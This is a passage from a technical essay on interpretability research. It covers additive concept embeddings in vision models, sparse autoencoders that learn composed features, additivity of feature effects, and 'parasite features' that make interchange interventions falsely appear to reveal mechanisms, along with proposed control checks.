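2. Whichever permitted training set they learn from, they classify all combinations correctly.
3. Different permitted training sets lead to the same probabilities for every image.

If all three hold, the embeddings must be linearly factored and orthogonal across concepts. The proof starts with the classifier that has the widest margin. Every training set can give the same probabilities only if every training image lies exactly on the margin, so changing the background cannot change the bird score. Each concept must then shift the embedding by a fixed amount in its own direction. The converse also holds under the same conditions.

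The third condition is very strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. The theorem would not apply to a classifier that got every combination right but whose confidence varied with the training set. The theorem also takes the encoder as given, whereas a real encoder learns from one biased dataset and may merge concepts that rarely appear separately.

Real vision models partly have this structure. The researchers tested many versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model trained on images and text) and DINO on image sets in which a few properties vary systematically, such as the shape, size, colour and position of an object. They estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging the embeddings of all images that share it. They then measured how much of the variation in the embeddings sums of these vectors explained, counting only directions that the linear classifiers used.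 The sums explained 40 to 60%, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, against 0.32 in an untrained network.

The models with more additive embeddings also did better on combinations that their linear classifiers had not been trained on. This is a correlation between models, and a better encoder might be more additive and more accurate for separate reasons. Particular pairs of concepts, such as the hurdles and stripes in Bareeva and colleagues' example, can also overlap strongly even when the average similarity is near 0.1.

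Additive embeddings could greatly reduce the data needed. Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the embeddings for two concepts are linearly factored and the concept vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per concept value are enough to build a linear classifier that correctly classifies all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. When they applied the method to pretrained models, accuracy exceeded 90% for some concepts and was much lower for others. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

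### Red triangles and blue squares

The part of an embedding that cannot be explained as a sum could include features for particular combinations. Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for these features. The dictionary for one vision transformer contained a feature for Granny Smith apples that combined "green" with "round". This doesn't show that the network itself combines them, because a sparse autoencoder can create such a feature even when the network stores the two parts separately.

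Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, demonstrated this in a network small enough for them to know its true features. Each input had the equivalent of one of two colours and one of two shapes. The network compressed each input into two numbers, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Sparse autoencoders trained on these numbers usually learned the equivalents of "red triangle" and "blue square" instead of "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square".

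The sparsity penalty explains most of this. If "red" is (1, 0) and "triangle" is (0, 1), a red triangle is (1, 1). With separate features, the autoencoder needs a strength of 1 for each, and the penalty is 2. A single feature that points diagonally needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the input perfectly, so training favours the diagonal feature.

Separate features incur a lower penalty when a colour or shape appears alone. A lone "red" incurs a penalty of 1 with its own feature, while two diagonal features would need a total strength of 1.41 to reproduce it. If all strengths are equal, the separate features should have the lower average penalty once more than about 59% of inputs contain a single concept. When Anders and colleagues raised this share to 75%, the autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably. The penalty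 is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and training may also settle on a worse solution than the best available. An extra penalty on similar directions did not help, because the four diagonals are just as far apart as the four true features.

Two colours and two shapes give four single features and four pairs, which is an unusually favourable case for learning pairs. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 single features and 100 pairs, and each pair would be rare. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the single features in such cases, except where two concepts nearly always occur together. Spurious composites often involve such concepts.

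Larger models show something similar. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for two language models and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Some features added information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others repeated what it already contained, and some of these resembled a mixture of several of its features.

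Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features to take such mixtures apart. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, fame, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with "E". A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts identified the original feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions. The researchers conclude that no single dictionary size provides a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

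For an image classifier, one dictionary might contain the feature "graffiti", and a larger one might contain "graffiti on a freight car". Switching off the first feature would affect graffiti in every class. Switching off the second might leave the other classes unaffected, but the classifier could still use the remaining features to recognise freight cars by their graffiti. Neither dictionary would be enough to determine how the network itself stores the combination.

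Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. Assuming that each embedding is a sum of a few basic features from a very large set, they prove that larger dictionaries, with a suitable limit on the number of active features, recover more of the basic features, starting with the most common. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. One feature in a small dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, while the largest dictionary had a separate feature for each.

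The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Peng and colleagues also found composed features in smaller dictionaries, and almost a third of the features did not persist. They suspect that limiting the number of active features too strictly causes some of the splitting and merging that others observe. Their proof also requires that any two basic features sometimes occur apart. If every monarch butterfly in the data sat on a flower and flowers appeared nowhere else, no dictionary of any size could separate the two.

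### Do the effects of features add up?

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activity at one layer. Later layers can combine the features, so two concepts that are additive in an embedding may interact in the class score. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured such interactions in language models. For each text, they took the 16 most active dictionary features and kept or removed random subsets of them. They recorded the model's output each time and fitted a formula in which every feature has one fixed effect. The *additivity residual* is the share of the variation in the output that the best-fitting formula does not explain.

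Residuals can look small even when an interaction is large. The imaginary snowplow logit from the first section is 0 with neither cue, 1 with either and 5 with both, so the interaction accounts for 3 of the 5 points. The best additive formula gives −0.75, 1.75, 1.75 and 4.25. It is off by 0.75 every time, and the residual is only

0.75² / 3.69 = 0.15,

where 3.69 is the variance of the four scores. An additive formula thus explains 85% of the variation in a score that consists largely of an interaction.

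In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the typical residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often small. When one model had to match a verb to its subject, for instance, the residual was 0.02, but it rose to 0.12 when the researchers replaced the 16 features with random mixtures of them that had the same total. Dictionary features therefore come closer to having separate effects than arbitrary directions do. Adding a term for each pair of features improved predictions in all 18 main comparisons.

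The effects of adding features from outside were much less predictable. The researchers combined 16 directions that others had published for steering a language model's answers to exam questions. The additivity residual was 0.64, so testing each direction separately would have revealed little about their combined effect. Pair terms reduced the residual to 0.39.

These figures all come from language models, but Kirichenko and colleagues provide some direct evidence on images. They found that a network's logits for a Waterbirds image were close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Bird and background therefore form a mostly additive composite in Waterbirds, which makes it an easy case for methods that reweight or subtract features. An accidental pair such as "red" and "city" could not combine additively.

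### Parasite features

Researchers often check a proposed mechanism by intervening on it. If changing a "water" direction changes the predicted bird, they conclude that the classifier uses water to recognise birds. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that such a test can succeed even when the network never uses the proposed mechanism.

In a common procedure called a *swap*, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, replaces the first run's activity along one direction with the second run's, and lets the first run continue. If the output changes as a simple algorithm would predict, the direction supposedly represents a variable in that algorithm. A search procedure finds the direction by trying to make the swaps succeed.

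Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron to a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly. The neuron encodes whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. With invented numbers, the neuron could be −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a second number, which controls the verb, could be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so "man" gives (−2, −1) and "woman" gives (2, −1).

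Suppose the search picks the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes. The subjects differ by (4, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (2, 2). Copying it into the sentence about the man changes his activity to (0, 1), and the model produces a plural verb. The idle neuron only supplied the difference between the inputs, and the diagonal turned part of that difference into a change in the neuron that controls the verb. The swap therefore wrongly suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women. The researchers call such a direction a *parasite feature*.

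They prove that this is possible under fairly ordinary conditions. One direction has to separate the inputs into two groups, with activity above δ_disc for one group and below −δ_disc for the other. A second direction has to control the output, giving one result above δ_steer and the other below −δ_steer. The two must not be parallel, and the groups must be compact enough that

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 × δ_disc).

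Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any normal activity and a steering threshold, "max" is the largest normal activity along the steering direction, and "spread" is the widest range within one group along the separating direction. If these conditions hold, some reversible linear change of coordinates makes every swap succeed, whether or not the network connects the two directions. A similar result provably holds for rotations, which are more restricted, under stricter conditions.

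Parasite features also appeared in real language models. In Pythia 1B, Sutter and colleagues found a direction through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English does not have. A second case was more worrying because the proposed mechanism was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column, and other researchers had suggested that language models might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the supposed "no carry" signal from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind worked well. But deleting the two-dimensional space that contained the signal only lowered the model's accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random spaces of the same size left it at 99.1%.

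The drop of 0.3 points is slightly larger than expected from chance variation, and other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion. The model might also represent the carry in a non-linear way that the search could not find. Still, the successful swaps do not show that the model normally uses this signal to add numbers.

### Controls for image classifiers

Sutter and colleagues did not test vision models, but much of the work on image classifiers relies on similar reasoning. For example, after Flovik edited the tower feature, the network made errors on petrol pumps. These errors show that the edited neurons matter, but the network may not use "tower" as a unit. Some edits avoid this problem because they make no claim about an existing mechanism. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to create a new link from snow to road, so they only needed to show that it worked.

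Deleting the proposed feature is the most obvious control, and it should do clearly more damage than deleting random directions of the same size. This check alone can miss a real mechanism, because self-repair can hide its loss, and it can pass a parasite feature that includes a direction the network needs. In the example with the idle neuron, deleting the diagonal changes the man's activity from (−2, −1) to (−0.5, 0.5), which makes the verb plural, so the gender feature looks necessary.

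A more informative check is to examine separately which direction distinguishes the inputs and which changes the output. Sutter and colleagues moved the activity to points across the plane their search had found and recorded the output at each one. For the genuine link between singular subjects and singular verbs, the two directions could be aligned. For the parasite features, they were perpendicular, so moving along the direction that separated the inputs did not change the output. In the invented example, moving only the idle neuron from −2 to 2 would expose the trick.

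Running the same search for a relation that the network almost certainly lacks is also useful. If the search can make a dog's collar colour control whether a classifier predicts "bus" or "truck", its success with "red" and "city" is weak evidence about what the network learned. Testing a known mechanism helps too, because a check that rejects it is too strict.

Images allow a further control that is harder to arrange with text. Researchers can make pairs of pictures that differ in a single concept, as Bareeva and colleagues did with their green boxes, and record how the activity changes. An intervention meant to replace "city" with "countryside" should produce a similar change. If it produces activity that no photograph does, the later layers may respond in ways they never do in normal use.

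Researchers can use the class scores to test an accidental combination before looking inside the network. They can photograph or assemble images of red vehicles and white vehicles, each in the city and in the countryside, and compute the interaction between colour and setting from the four average "bus" logits. If the interaction is close to zero, a "red and city" feature that changes the prediction when switched on is probably either a parasite or a feature whose effect something else cancels. If the interaction is large, deleting the right feature should shrink it and leave the separate effects of colour and setting about the same.
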